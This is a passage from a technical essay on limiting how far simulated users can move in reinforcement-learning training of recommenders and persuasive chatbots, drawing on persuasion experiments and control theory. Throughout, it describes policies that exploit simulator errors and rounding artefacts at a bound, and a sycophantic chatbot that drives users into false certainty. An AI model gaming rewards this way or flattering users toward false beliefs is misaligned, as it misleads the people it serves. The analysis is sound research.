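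Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues (2021) built *RecSim NG*, software for models of this kind. They noted that fixed datasets are often a poor basis for predicting how users would respond to actions that the system that produced the data did not take. The software lets a developer specify causes and effects, including hidden ones such as satisfaction and frustration, and estimate their sizes from behaviour. The developer still decides which causes to include, and if the model leaves out distrust, its users cannot become distrustful, however much data is used.

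Simulated users trained on old logs can sometimes predict responses to a new policy well. Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, studied the screen where new YouTube Music users pick artists they like. They trained simulated users on logs from one policy for choosing which artists to show, then tested a different policy on 200,000 simulated users. The simulation predicted that people would select 1.36% more artists, and the increase after launch was 1.17%.

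Hsu and colleagues attribute this to varied training data and a new policy that was not radically different from the old one. That similarity limits what their result can justify, because a policy that changes selections by about 1% has not searched far for unusual responses.

They also used the simulation to choose among nine settings of another policy. The best-scoring setting increased selections by 2.35% in simulation but by only 0.79% in a large live experiment. For two other settings, the simulated and live results differed by less than 0.2 percentage points. The margins of error are wide enough that chance could explain the larger gap, but a developer should expect the highest of several noisy scores to be an overestimate. Training a policy amounts to choosing among far more than nine options.

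### How far chatbots move opinions

Experiments on persuasion by chatbots show that the evidence for an update cap can quickly go out of date. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* that talking with a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, and they followed up two months later. In 2025, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, by Hause Lin and colleagues, reported that such conversations could shift voters' preferences. Belief in a conspiracy theory and preference for a candidate are different measures, so neither study can set a cap on how far someone's view of a tax policy moves.

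Two sets of experiments from overlapping research teams are similar enough to compare. Both recruited UK adults online and measured agreement with political statements on a 0 to 100 scale.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 76,977 people who talked with language models that tried to persuade them on one of 707 issues, for nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, participants' agreement rose by 9.4 points in the average condition, and by 15.2 points among those who had disagreed at the start. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

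The 2026 experiments compared AI systems with human persuaders. Across four studies, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations. The attitude studies covered ten policies, and the control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included randomly chosen members of the public, winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and elite competitive debaters. The debaters were paid for eight hours of preparation and could win a £1,000 prize. Many later returned for about eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI system that had beaten them.

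| Persuader | Experiments | Average rise in agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 2026 | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 2026 | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 2026 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 2026 | 8.3 |
| AI, average condition | 2025 | 9.4 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 2026 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 2025 | 11.8 |
| AI, first two studies | 2026 | 13.9 |
| AI, most persuasive design (estimate) | 2025 | 15.9 |

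In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among those who answered the policy questions, the effect of the AI conversations had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. A simulated user whose change of opinion never fades may therefore be realistic on the day of an AI conversation but show nearly seven times the real effect months later.

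### Would an earlier cap have allowed the later results?

A developer who limited the average shift to 9.4 points, the 2025 figure for the average condition, would have excluded the 2026 figure of 13.9 points. A limit of 11.8 points, from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, would also have excluded it. Only the estimate for the most persuasive design, 15.9 points, was high enough to include it.

Hackenburg and colleagues obtained that estimate by searching their own data for the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt, training and information about the user, so it is closer to what an optimised policy might achieve than to an average over everything they tried. Among people who disagreed at the start, the same design would raise agreement by an estimated 26.5 points, so a simulation of opponents needs a higher limit than one of a mixed population.

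Some of the increase from 9.4 to 13.9 points may come from differences between the 2025 and 2026 studies rather than from better persuaders. The control groups differed, and the 2026 conversations were longer, with a median of 14 minutes. The debaters also chose the ten policies they expected to argue most persuasively, whereas the 2025 experiments covered hundreds of issues. A cap for chatbots in general would have to allow for longer conversations and chosen topics anyway, since a deployed chatbot can do both.

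Data on human persuaders would have produced an even tighter cap. The 2025 review *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combined studies comparing messages written by language models with messages written by people. The average difference in persuasiveness was 0.02 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero. A developer could reasonably have concluded that AI systems can be no more persuasive than the best human persuaders.

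The first two studies in the 2026 experiments tested 275 human persuaders, and the best individual estimate was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI average. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a new member of any group of human persuaders would have less than a 0.1% chance of exceeding the AI average. A cap at the 99.9th percentile of human persuaders would therefore have excluded the AI average. The review did warn against relying on its own average, since about three-quarters of the variation in its results reflected real differences between studies rather than chance.

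The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they supply. They wrote 294 words per reply and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI systems to the length and speed of a debater's messages, the number of claims fell to about 12 and the advantage over coached debaters disappeared. Human persuaders had never been able to supply so many claims so quickly, so data on human persuaders could not show how people would respond to them.

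In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested the effect of optimising a chatbot for persuasion. They trained a model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. For a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the average effect from about 6 points to about 9, so a cap on belief change based on the original chatbot would have been about a third too low for the optimised version. The method added only about 0.6 points on average to the most advanced models.

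### From an average to an individual

An average effect of 10 points can mean that every participant moved 10 points, or that half moved 20 and the rest did not move. In the second case, if a developer caps every simulated user at 10 points, the average falls to 5. Capping at the average therefore makes the simulated average too low unless everyone responds identically.

The average shift sets a weak limit on how many people can have moved a long way. If nobody moved away from the persuader, an average shift of 13.9 points means that at most about 28% of people moved 50 points or more towards the persuader, since 13.9 is about 28% of 50. If some people did move away, that share could be higher.

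The 2026 experiments give some idea of how far individuals moved. After talking with an AI system, 48% of participants who had opposed a policy supported it, compared with 24% to 34% of initial opponents across the groups that talked with human persuaders. If the midpoint of the scale separates opposition from support, someone who starts at 20 must move more than 30 points to support the policy. Under a cap of 13.9 points, only opponents who start above 36 could change sides.

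Some of those changes probably had nothing to do with persuasion. People give different answers to the same question on different days, and no experiment can show how a particular person would have answered without the conversation. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), 1,052 American adults answered the same survey questions twice, two weeks apart, and gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. The largest individual change in an experiment may therefore be partly noise, and a cap at that value would be too loose.

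Random assignment identifies the average effect in a group more reliably than the effect on any one member, so a developer can apply the limit to the group average. For example, the average shift among 1,000 simulated users after one conversation might have to stay below 20 points, while individual users may move further. The policy could still move a few users very far, so this limit works best alongside a looser one on individuals.

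### Do language-model participants shift too much?

When a language model plays a user, its opinions can shift much more than a person's. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compared simulated and human reactions to news stories that framed an issue in a particular way. Among people, the average effect on opinions was 0.10 standard deviations. When the language model Qwen played people described by their demographics, the effect was 0.64 standard deviations. With more detailed descriptions of people's attitudes, it fell to between 0.39 and 0.48.

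Park and colleagues found a similar exaggeration when they repeated five published experiments with 1,052 participants and a simulation of each participant. When the simulations were based on demographic descriptions, the simulated effects were a median of 8.2 times as large as the human ones. Adding each person's survey answers and a two-hour interview reduced this to 4.9 times. The simulations ranked the experiments well by effect size, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.94 for most types of description, though five experiments are too few to establish this firmly.

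Other evidence also suggests that language models predict the direction of an effect better than its size. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar et al.) tested GPT-4's predictions on 469 effects from 70 survey experiments and concluded that the model could predict many of the results. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that some models reproduced the direction of human results, while others exaggerated or distorted their size.

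But the exaggeration is not universal. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics, including universal basic income, before and after they read three Reddit comments. Each of six language models then simulated every participant, using that person's starting view and the same comments. The simulated participants changed their views more often than the real ones did, but their changes tended to be smaller.

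The models' average change was only slightly larger than people's, but they made too many small shifts and too few large ones. An update cap would not correct the excess of small shifts, and it would make large ones even rarer.

Pohl and colleagues also found that the models could not predict people's final views without their starting views, even when given a description of each person's demographics and personality. In a simulation with several rounds, each round starts from the views the model produced in the previous one. These may drift away from realistic ones, so accuracy after one set of comments does not guarantee accuracy after ten.

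### Does rescaling help?

A developer might measure how much a language model exaggerates and divide its shifts by that number, but a number that fits one model and one kind of message may be badly wrong for another. Qwen's framing effects were 6.4 times as large as people's with demographic descriptions, and those of Google's Gemma model were 4.5 times as large. The models that read Reddit comments hardly exaggerated the average shift.

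Division also can't change the direction of an effect. In one of the five experiments that Park and colleagues repeated, people showed an effect of only 0.04 standard deviations. The simulation with demographic descriptions produced an effect of 0.23, and the one with survey answers produced −0.16. Dividing by the median exaggeration for each type of description gives 0.03 and −0.03. Both are close to the human effect in size, but the second still has the wrong sign. A policy trained on it would learn the opposite of what works.

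Rescaling does not change which message looks best, and this is the more serious problem. If a simulated user moves 40 points after one message and 30 after another, dividing by five gives 8 and 6, and a policy rewarded for persuasion will still choose the first. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found that language models and people agreed only slightly on which arguments were persuasive, with scores from 0.079 to 0.178 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People responded more to new content and assertive language, while the models favoured arguments that stayed close to the topic and had certain kinds of formatting. A policy trained on the models could therefore learn to use that formatting and still persuade few people, even after rescaling.

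Matching the simulated answers to human ones before any persuasion doesn't solve the problem either. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* tested a correction fitted to the simulated control group and applied to everyone. For Qwen with demographic descriptions, the correction raised the typical error in the framing effects from 0.44 to 0.70. The likely reason is that simulated answers vary too little, and stretching them to match the human spread also stretches the effects.

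A better approach combines simulated responses with some human ones. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) studies several such methods, including prediction-powered estimation. Suppose a language model predicts an average shift of 40 points in a large group. Researchers then test 200 members of the group and find an average shift of 10 points, where the model predicted 38. The model was 28 points too high for these members, so the corrected estimate for the whole group is 12.

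This works if the 200 people are a random sample of the group and receive the same message as everyone else. An optimised policy keeps writing new messages, and the correction for an old message may not apply to them. So the developer would have to keep testing new messages on people during training, at least on a sample.

Testing whether a simulated user seems human is no substitute for comparing it with behavioural data, because it could write exactly like a person and still change its mind six times as much as a person would. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews how researchers have validated simulations. The methods include asking readers to tell human text from a model's and checking whether results look plausible to experts.

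### What a rough bound can rule out

Some limits hold under any policy because they come from people's bodies rather than their habits. A day has 24 hours, and adults read silently at about 240 words a minute. The AI systems in the 2026 experiments wrote replies averaging 294 words. At that speed, a person could read at most 11 such replies in a 14-minute conversation, while a language model can take in hundreds. A limit on reading speed is especially useful if AI systems persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information, because it prevents the policy from gaining by supplying more than anyone could read.

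A bound based on past behaviour can also be useful without being close to the true maximum. A developer could have derived a limit of 20 points on the average shift after one conversation from experiments a year older than the 2026 results, and that limit would have allowed those results for the participants as a whole. Language-model users that exaggerate as much as those in Park's experiments would still exceed it. If people move by 10 points and the simulation multiplies this by 4.9, the simulated users move by 49 points, more than twice the limit.

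The same limit is too loose to catch a simulation that moves 15 points where people move 10. A developer who tightened it to 11 points would have to be confident that no future policy will be more persuasive than the systems people have already met. In these experiments, a more persuasive system appeared within about a year.

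## Does a bound move the exploit to its edge?

Suppose a policy earns one point for every minute that a simulated viewer stays, and the developer adds a two-hour session cap. A full two-hour session still earns 120 points, while an ordinary 40-minute session earns 40. The policy will therefore learn to keep the viewer for the full two hours, and if an error in the simulator makes this easy, it will learn to exploit that error.

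The edge argument against plausibility bounds assumes that the simulated reward keeps rising with the bounded quantity up to the limit, that the policy can control that quantity, and that no penalty grows fast enough to make the policy stop earlier. If all three assumptions are true, the best policy pushes the quantity to the limit. The bound is then binding, meaning that loosening it would raise the policy's score.

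In the simplest case, the policy chooses a quantity $x$ between 0 and a limit $c$, and each unit earns $a$ points:

$$\max_{0 \le x \le c} \; a x.$$

The best choice is the cap $c$ if $a$ is positive and 0 if $a$ is negative. When $a$ is positive, halving the cap halves the score, but the policy still does as much as the cap allows.

### Bang-bang control

The same thing can happen at every step of a longer task. The fastest way to move a cart to a mark and stop it there is to accelerate at full power and then brake at full power. Engineers call this bang-bang control, because the controller uses only its two extreme settings.

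*Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) explains when it occurs. The best action at any moment maximises the immediate reward plus the value of the situation it leads to. Suppose an action $u$ can take any value from −1 to 1 and changes the situation in proportion to $u$. The part of the total that depends on the action is then $pu$ minus any penalty for acting, where $p$ is the value of pushing the situation a little further. The table shows the best action for three values of $p$.

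| Cost of the action | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 1.5$ | $p = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\lvert u \rvert$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $u^2$ | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

If the penalty is proportional to the size of the action, as with fuel use, the controller either does nothing, when $p$ is small, or goes to the limit, when $p$ is large. With a squared penalty, each extra unit of action adds a larger penalty than the last, so the best action stays inside the limits until $p$ reaches 2.

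The same distinction applies to a simulated viewer. If every minute of viewing adds the same small amount of annoyance, and the policy gains more reward from the minute than it loses from the annoyance, it will still extend the session to the cap. Annoyance that builds up faster as the session goes on can make the policy stop earlier.

### The shadow price of a limit

A developer can measure how strongly a limit holds a policy back. Let $J^*(c)$ be the highest return that any policy can earn under the limit $c$. The shadow price is the rate at which this return rises as the limit loosens:

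$$\text{shadow price} = \frac{dJ^*(c)}{dc}.$$

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes the shadow price as the value of one more unit of the constrained resource. It is zero if the best policy never reaches the limit. In the linear example, it is $a$.

The higher a limit's shadow price, the better the evidence for that limit has to be. Suppose each minute earns one point and the data support any session cap from 90 to 150 minutes. The policy's score could then be anything from 90 to 150, depending on which cap the developer chooses. If the best policy would stop at 80 minutes even without a cap, the shadow price is zero and the same uncertainty doesn't affect the score.

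The gain from slightly relaxing a limit can be a poor guide to the gain from relaxing a much looser one. In the earlier example of user tampering, each right-wing article multiplied a strong-left user's probability of clicking on left-wing articles by 1.1. With a session cap of five articles, the best policy shows five left-wing articles, and a sixth would add 0.4 expected clicks. With a cap of 30, the best policy starts with seven right-wing articles, and a 31st article would add 0.75 expected clicks. Both policies use the whole session, but five articles are too few for the manipulation to gain more clicks than it loses. A bound on one quantity can therefore remove an exploit that depends on another.

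To estimate how much the score would rise if a limit were loosened, a developer can loosen it slightly, retrain the policy and compare the scores. Some learning algorithms estimate this during training instead. They penalise the policy for each unit of the limited quantity, raising the penalty per unit while the policy is over the limit and lowering it while the policy is under. *CLAUSE* (2025) does this for a system that answers questions from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. Its penalty for delay is meant to equal the average gain in accuracy from one more interaction step.

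The learned charge is only an estimate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) simulates a producer that chooses between dirty and clean energy under an emissions limit. The learned charge settled near 1.40, but the correct shadow price was 1.20. Methods that learn a charge also usually limit an average over many runs, so a policy can offset a few implausibly long sessions with many short ones.

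### Overshooting a soft bound

A soft bound can let the policy settle slightly beyond the limit. With a penalty proportional to the excess, a high enough price per unit stops every deliberate overrun. But a developer may prefer to square the excess, so that small overruns cost little and large ones cost a lot. Above the limit, the policy then maximises

$$a x - \frac{\lambda}{2}(x - c)^2.$$

The slope of this expression is $a - \lambda(x - c)$, which is zero at

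$$x = c + \frac{a}{\lambda}.$$

The policy overshoots the limit by $a/\lambda$. If $a$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is 10, the overshoot is 0.1, and raising $\lambda$ to 100 reduces it to 0.01. It never reaches zero, because the penalty for a very small excess is almost zero.

Whether an overshoot of 0.1 matters depends on the unit. It is only six seconds if sessions are capped at 120 minutes, but if a belief between 0 and 1 can move by at most 0.1 per message, it results in twice the permitted change.

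A developer who knows $a$ can start the penalty earlier, at $c - a/\lambda$, so that the policy settles at $c$. But $a$ may change as the policy learns stronger tactics, and if it triples, the policy again ends up beyond the limit. The developer can recover $a$, the reward for one more unit, by multiplying the overshoot by $\lambda$.

Wang, Tao and Liu (2026), in *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated underwater vehicles in twelve combinations of vehicle and task. One policy received a fixed bonus for gentle commands, and another had a budget in watts, with a penalty for power use that adjusted during training. The policy with the budget used the least power in all twelve cases, between 14% and 65% less than a policy trained on the task alone.

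One vehicle that had to hold its position used slightly more power with the fixed bonus, 2,029 watts instead of 1,908, though the difference is small compared with the variation between episodes. The budget reduced power use to 751 watts, but the vehicle succeeded in only 56% of episodes, compared with 71% without an energy term. The bonus depended on the size of the commands and the budget on actual power, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of an adjustable penalty.

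### The campaign problem

The edge argument is easiest to examine in the bounded-confidence model, where people average their opinion only with opinions within a distance $\varepsilon$ of their own. Hegselmann and colleagues added a strategic speaker who can state any opinion at each stage, sincere or not, and wants as many listeners as possible to end up in a target range.

A single listener moves halfway to any message within $\varepsilon$ of their current position, so the message that moves them most is exactly $\varepsilon$ away. With $\varepsilon = 0.15$, a listener at 0.2 does not respond to messages at 0.8. A speaker who wants to move the listener to 0.8 starts with a message at 0.35, which moves the listener to 0.275, so the next message can be at 0.425. Each message moves the listener by 0.075, so reaching 0.8 takes eight messages.

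Halving $\varepsilon$ doubles the number of messages to 16. Without a threshold, a listener who moves halfway to every message would need only two messages at 1, going from 0.2 to 0.6 and then to 0.8. The bound slows this speaker a great deal but does not stop them.

Hegselmann and colleagues prove a similar result for a group of $n$ voters who also influence one another. In their Lemma 4.2, the voters' starting opinions and the target range must all lie between $\varepsilon$ and $1 - \varepsilon$. The speaker can then bring every voter into the target range within

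$$\frac{2n+1}{\varepsilon} + 2$$

stages. The condition leaves enough room to place a message at full distance from any voter. Near 0 or 1, the scale itself gets in the way. For example, if a listener at 0.5 has $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and the target is close to 0, the speaker can do no better than repeat 0. This halves the listener's opinion each time, so the steps become smaller and smaller.

The proof constructs a campaign mostly from messages at the edge. While the voters are more than $\varepsilon$ apart, the speaker places each message $\varepsilon$ above the lowest voter, who moves up by at least $\varepsilon/n$. Once the voters are within $\varepsilon$ of one another, a message halfway between the lowest and the highest brings them to a single opinion. The speaker then moves the group towards the target with messages at distance $\varepsilon$, each shifting it by $\varepsilon/(n+1)$.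 The last message is closer so that the group does not overshoot the target range. This proves that edge messages are enough to win everyone over, but not that they are the fastest way.

Hegselmann and colleagues looked for the best campaigns in a small test case. Eleven voters start at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, $\varepsilon$ is 0.15, and the target runs from 0.375 to 0.625. Four of the voters start too close to the ends of the scale for the lemma to apply. Its formula would have allowed 155 stages, but the best campaign takes far fewer.

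Three voters are in the target range at the start. The best campaigns convince four voters with two messages, five with three, and six with four to six. With seven to nine messages, the best known campaigns convince eight, and Hegselmann and colleagues could not determine whether more is possible. With ten messages, the speaker can convince all 11.

They say the controls have no obvious pattern. In the campaign that convinced everyone, the speaker targets voter 3 first, then places two messages at the centre of the target range, then targets voters 10, 6, 9, 3, 4 and 7, and finishes at the centre. This counts against a simple rule such as "always pull the most distant voter". It is weaker evidence against the edge argument, because the irregularity is in which voter the speaker targets. In the solutions they proved optimal, the early messages lie exactly at distance $\varepsilon$ from some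 voter.

The ten-message campaign provides little independent support for the edge argument. Hegselmann and colleagues found it with a search that allowed only two kinds of message, one at distance $\varepsilon$ from a chosen voter and one at the centre of the target range. Seven of the ten messages are of the first kind.

The exact edge is not always best in a group, because a message that pulls one voter in the right direction may pull another in the wrong one. A message at 0.35 is exactly 0.15 from both the voter at 0.2 and the voter at 0.5. The voter at 0.5 is already in the middle of the target range, and the message moves that voter down to 0.4625. If the speaker moves the message down by one millionth, the voter at 0.5 no longer hears it. When Hegselmann and colleagues placed their messages one millionth inside the edge, they found a four-message campaign that convinced six voters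 instead of five.

A longer campaign doesn't always help the speaker either. In one test with randomly chosen starting opinions, the best campaign convinced five voters with two messages but only three voters with three messages, because the voters also kept influencing one another. In such a case, a policy rewarded for convincing voters would stop before reaching a cap of three messages if it could choose when to stop.

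The edge argument is also about the best policy, which training may not find. A genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly combines and alters its most successful attempts, convinced at most nine voters in ten stages. A planner that looked only five messages ahead convinced eight. A weak learner may make a bound look safer than it is, so a developer who later switches to a stronger learner would have to test the bound again.

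### A rounding error at the threshold

Hegselmann and colleagues first searched with ordinary computer arithmetic and found a campaign that convinced ten voters in ten stages. When they recalculated the campaign with exact fractions, it convinced four, only one more than were in the target range at the start.

The error came from the threshold. Computers usually store numbers with a fixed number of binary digits, which cannot represent 0.2 exactly, just as a finite decimal cannot represent one third. The rounding error is tiny and usually harmless, but the model checks whether two opinions are at most $\varepsilon$ apart, and when the distance is exactly $\varepsilon$, a tiny error can change the result.

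They show this with six voters evenly spaced from 0 to 1, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and no speaker. With exact arithmetic, the voters form two equal groups after six stages, at about 0.33 and 0.67. Their program wrongly treated 0.4 and 0.6 as more than 0.2 apart. The two sides should have mirrored each other throughout, but this first error permanently broke the symmetry.

Such ties are rare when opinions are random, but an optimised speaker makes them common because the strongest message for a given voter lies exactly on the threshold. The search can then favour campaigns that rounding errors happen to help. So the bound, which was meant to keep listeners plausible, gave the optimiser a new simulator artefact to exploit.

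Exact fractions solve the problem but take longer to compute. A developer can also use a safety margin. In one version of their calculations, Hegselmann and colleagues excluded every campaign in which two opinions were further apart than $\varepsilon$ by less than 0.00001. In another, they moved the margin to the other side of the threshold, which let in some impossible campaigns but gave an upper limit on what any possible campaign could achieve. A developer could run a similar test on any hard bound by tightening and loosening it very slightly. If this changes the score from four voters to ten, the score depends on the arithmetic rather than on how people behave.

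Alternatively, the threshold could be gradual. If the weight of a message fell smoothly to zero around $\varepsilon$, a rounding error would change the listener's opinion only slightly. The strongest message would then lie at the distance where widening the gap further reduces the message's weight just enough to cancel the added pull. The developer would need evidence about how quickly the weight falls.

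### What learned policies do

Seyde and colleagues looked for bang-bang behaviour in simulated robots on tasks such as making a four-legged robot run. An ordinary policy can apply any force within the limits. They replaced it with one that could choose only the two extremes for each joint, and the restricted policy generally did as well with four learning algorithms. Ordinary policies also drifted towards the extremes on several tasks.

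Later work has built on this result. Seyde, Werner and colleagues (2024), in *Growing Q-Networks*, start with a few coarse actions and add finer ones during training. *Selective Growing Q-Networks (SGQN)* (2026) adds them only where the policy's estimates suggest finer control would help. But these studies concern forces a policy sets directly. A recommender controls how long a viewer stays only indirectly, so the studies support the edge argument by analogy.

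A policy can also choose values near a limit for reasons unrelated to the reward. In *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated body with 80 leg muscles to walk. Their first policy drew each command from a bell curve and clipped any value outside the permitted range, which put 89% of its commands within 5% of a limit. A policy whose distribution was confined to that range put only 15% there and earned slightly more reward.

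The difference between algorithms can be even larger. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, on a maze task with a simulated humanoid, 0.7% of one algorithm's commands were close to a limit, compared with 92.3% of another's. A developer who finds a policy at a limit therefore cannot assume that the limit is lowering its score. A better test is to loosen the limit, retrain and see whether the score rises.

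A policy also doesn't need to spend much time at the limits to score well. In *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC*, Shamass (2026) tested a standard learning algorithm on the cart problem, where full power in one direction or the other is always best. The algorithm took an average of 31.6 time steps to reach the target, close to the best possible 30.3, although it used at least 90% of full power on only 32% of steps. Shamass then changed the algorithm to push actions towards the limits. Going to the limit was easy, as in the campaign problem, and the changed algorithm used at least 90% of full power on 99% of steps. But it reached the target in only 2% of episodes, because it did not learn when to switch direction.

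A developer also has to check the limits on the simulated people, not just those on the system acting on them. *Alleviating Community Fear in Disasters via Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulates a community whose level of fear runs from 0 to 1, with several controllers that try to reduce it. The simulation had to stop fear from falling below zero on 58.8% of steps, even though none of the controllers ever reached its maximum strength.

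### When a bound still helps

A bound at least makes the exploit smaller. Suppose an error in the simulator lets a policy hold every viewer for 30 hours, while real viewers would leave after 40 minutes. At one point per minute, the policy scores 1,800 in simulation and 40 in reality. A two-hour cap reduces the simulated score to 120, so the overestimate falls from 1,760 points to 80.

The developer may still choose the wrong policy. Suppose an honest policy keeps viewers for 90 minutes both in simulation and in reality. The exploiting policy still scores higher in simulation, by 120 points to 90. If the developer tightens the cap to 80 minutes, both policies score 80. When one policy holds every simulated viewer longer than another, a cap that only cuts off the excess can make their scores equal but cannot reverse their order.

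A cap is more useful against an exploit that depends on a few extreme runs. Suppose one policy keeps 99% of viewers for 60 minutes and the remaining 1% for 30 hours, while another keeps everyone for 70 minutes. Without a cap, the first policy averages 77.4 points and wins. With a two-hour cap, its average falls to 60.6 and the second policy wins. Any cap below about 17 hours gives the same winner, so the cap doesn't have to be precise.

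The edge may also be realistic, since some real people reach it, but a policy may bring everyone there. If the session cap is the 99th percentile of recorded sessions, about one recorded session in a hundred is that long or longer. In the earlier example of viewers who have a 5% chance of leaving after each item, the average session has 20 items and the 99th percentile is 90. A policy that holds every viewer for 90 items stays within the cap, but its average session is 4.5 times as long as the recorded average.

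A developer can limit the whole distribution instead, by allowing at most 1% of simulated sessions to exceed the recorded 99th percentile, at most 10% to exceed the 90th, and so on. With enough of these limits, a policy can do little more than reproduce the recorded distribution. This removes most of the exploit, but it also hides any real increase in viewing that a new policy would cause. The method is therefore better for detecting suspicious results than for predicting how people will respond to a much better recommender.

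A rising penalty can keep the policy away from the edge. Suppose $x$ minutes of viewing earn $x$ points but also cause fatigue that subtracts $0.00625x^2$ points. The best session is then 80 minutes, and a two-hour cap has no effect on it. If the true fatigue penalty is half as large, the best session is 160 minutes and the cap becomes binding. A cap is a useful backup here because it limits the damage when the developer has overestimated fatigue.

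Not every user model has such a penalty. In SlateQ's time budget, an extra point of satisfaction adds more viewing time when satisfaction is already high, so a successful policy tends towards whatever session cap the developer adds. The developer should add fatigue only if there is evidence for it, since an invented penalty would make the policy look restrained without making real viewers leave sooner.

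A developer can also penalise the policy for extreme actions, but this had mixed results in the robot experiments. When He and colleagues trained a simulated dog to stand, two such penalties reduced the share of commands near a limit from 24% to 2.5% or less, with little change in reward. Seyde and colleagues found that penalties reduced performance on one running task. On tasks where rewards were rare, penalised policies that were free to choose small actions avoided the penalty by doing almost nothing, and earned no reward. In *Growing Q-Networks*, Seyde and colleagues note that action costs can hinder exploration early in training, so a developer might add the penalty only after the policy has learned the task.

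## Large belief change in small permitted steps

If each message can change a belief by at most $d$, then $n$ messages can change it by as much as $nd$. With a cap of 5 percentage points per message, 20 messages can take a simulated user from 0% to 100%. Limiting the total change to 20 points over 100 messages would require a cap of 0.2 points per message, and the user could then hardly learn anything from a single message.

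In a hypothetical example, a user gives a false claim a 50% chance of being true, and a chatbot then sends a series of messages that all support it. Each message is weak evidence and multiplies the user's odds by 1.5.

| Messages | No cap | 5-point cap | 1-point cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 83.5% | 70% | 54% |
| 8 | 96.2% | 89.5% | 58% |
| 12 | 99.2% | 97.7% | 62% |
| 15 | 99.8% | 99.3% | 65% |
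| 50 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.1% |

Without a cap, the user's belief passes 99% after 12 messages. The largest step is the first, from 50% to 60%, so a 10-point cap would change nothing. A 5-point cap shortens the first seven steps, but the later ones are already under 5 points, and the belief passes 99% after 15 messages. Even with a 1-point cap, it passes 99% after 50 messages. Capping the change in odds has the same weakness. If no message can multiply the odds by more than 1.2, the belief passes 99% after 26 messages.

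### A rational user and an agreeable chatbot

This example assumes that the chatbot supports the false claim every time. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows how a conversation can become one-sided even when the chatbot has no view of its own to promote, because the chatbot is sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with whatever the user says.

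One of their examples is a user who is unsure whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In the simulation vaccines are safe, but neither the user nor the chatbot knows this. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random according to their current belief. A user who thinks there is a 70% chance that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a probability of 3/5 of pointing to the truth and 2/5 of pointing the wrong way.
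3. The chatbot chooses a reply. With probability $\pi$ it is sycophantic and makes whichever claim most strengthens the opinion the user has just stated, whether or not the claim is true. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces of evidence at random and reports it accurately.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

Chandra and colleagues first tested a naive user, who assumes that every reply is an accurate report of randomly chosen evidence. Since 3/5 is 1.5 times 2/5, each reply multiplies or divides this user's odds by 1.5, as in the example above. To become 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, the user needs 12 more replies for that claim than against it.

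They started every user at 50% and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of $\pi$ from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They counted a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user reached 99% confidence in the false claim at any point.

With a fully honest chatbot, the rate was very low but not zero, because honest evidence sometimes favours the false claim many times in a row. The chance that the false claim ever gets 12 replies ahead is $(2/3)^{12}$, or 0.8%. At $\pi = 0.1$, the rate was already significantly higher than with the honest chatbot, and at full sycophancy it reached 0.5.

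The rate stops at one half because a fully sycophantic chatbot reinforces whatever the user says, so the other half of users become certain of the truth. Chandra and colleagues attribute the outcome to the opinion the user states first, but in their model that opinion only makes the matching outcome more likely. A user who starts by calling vaccines dangerous moves to 60% confidence that they are, and still has a 40% chance of calling them safe in the next round. Calculated from these probabilities, the chance that the first opinion becomes the final belief is about 74%.

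The two halves cancel out, so the average belief stays at 50% even though nearly every user becomes certain one way or the other. A developer who limits only the average shift across users would miss this change.

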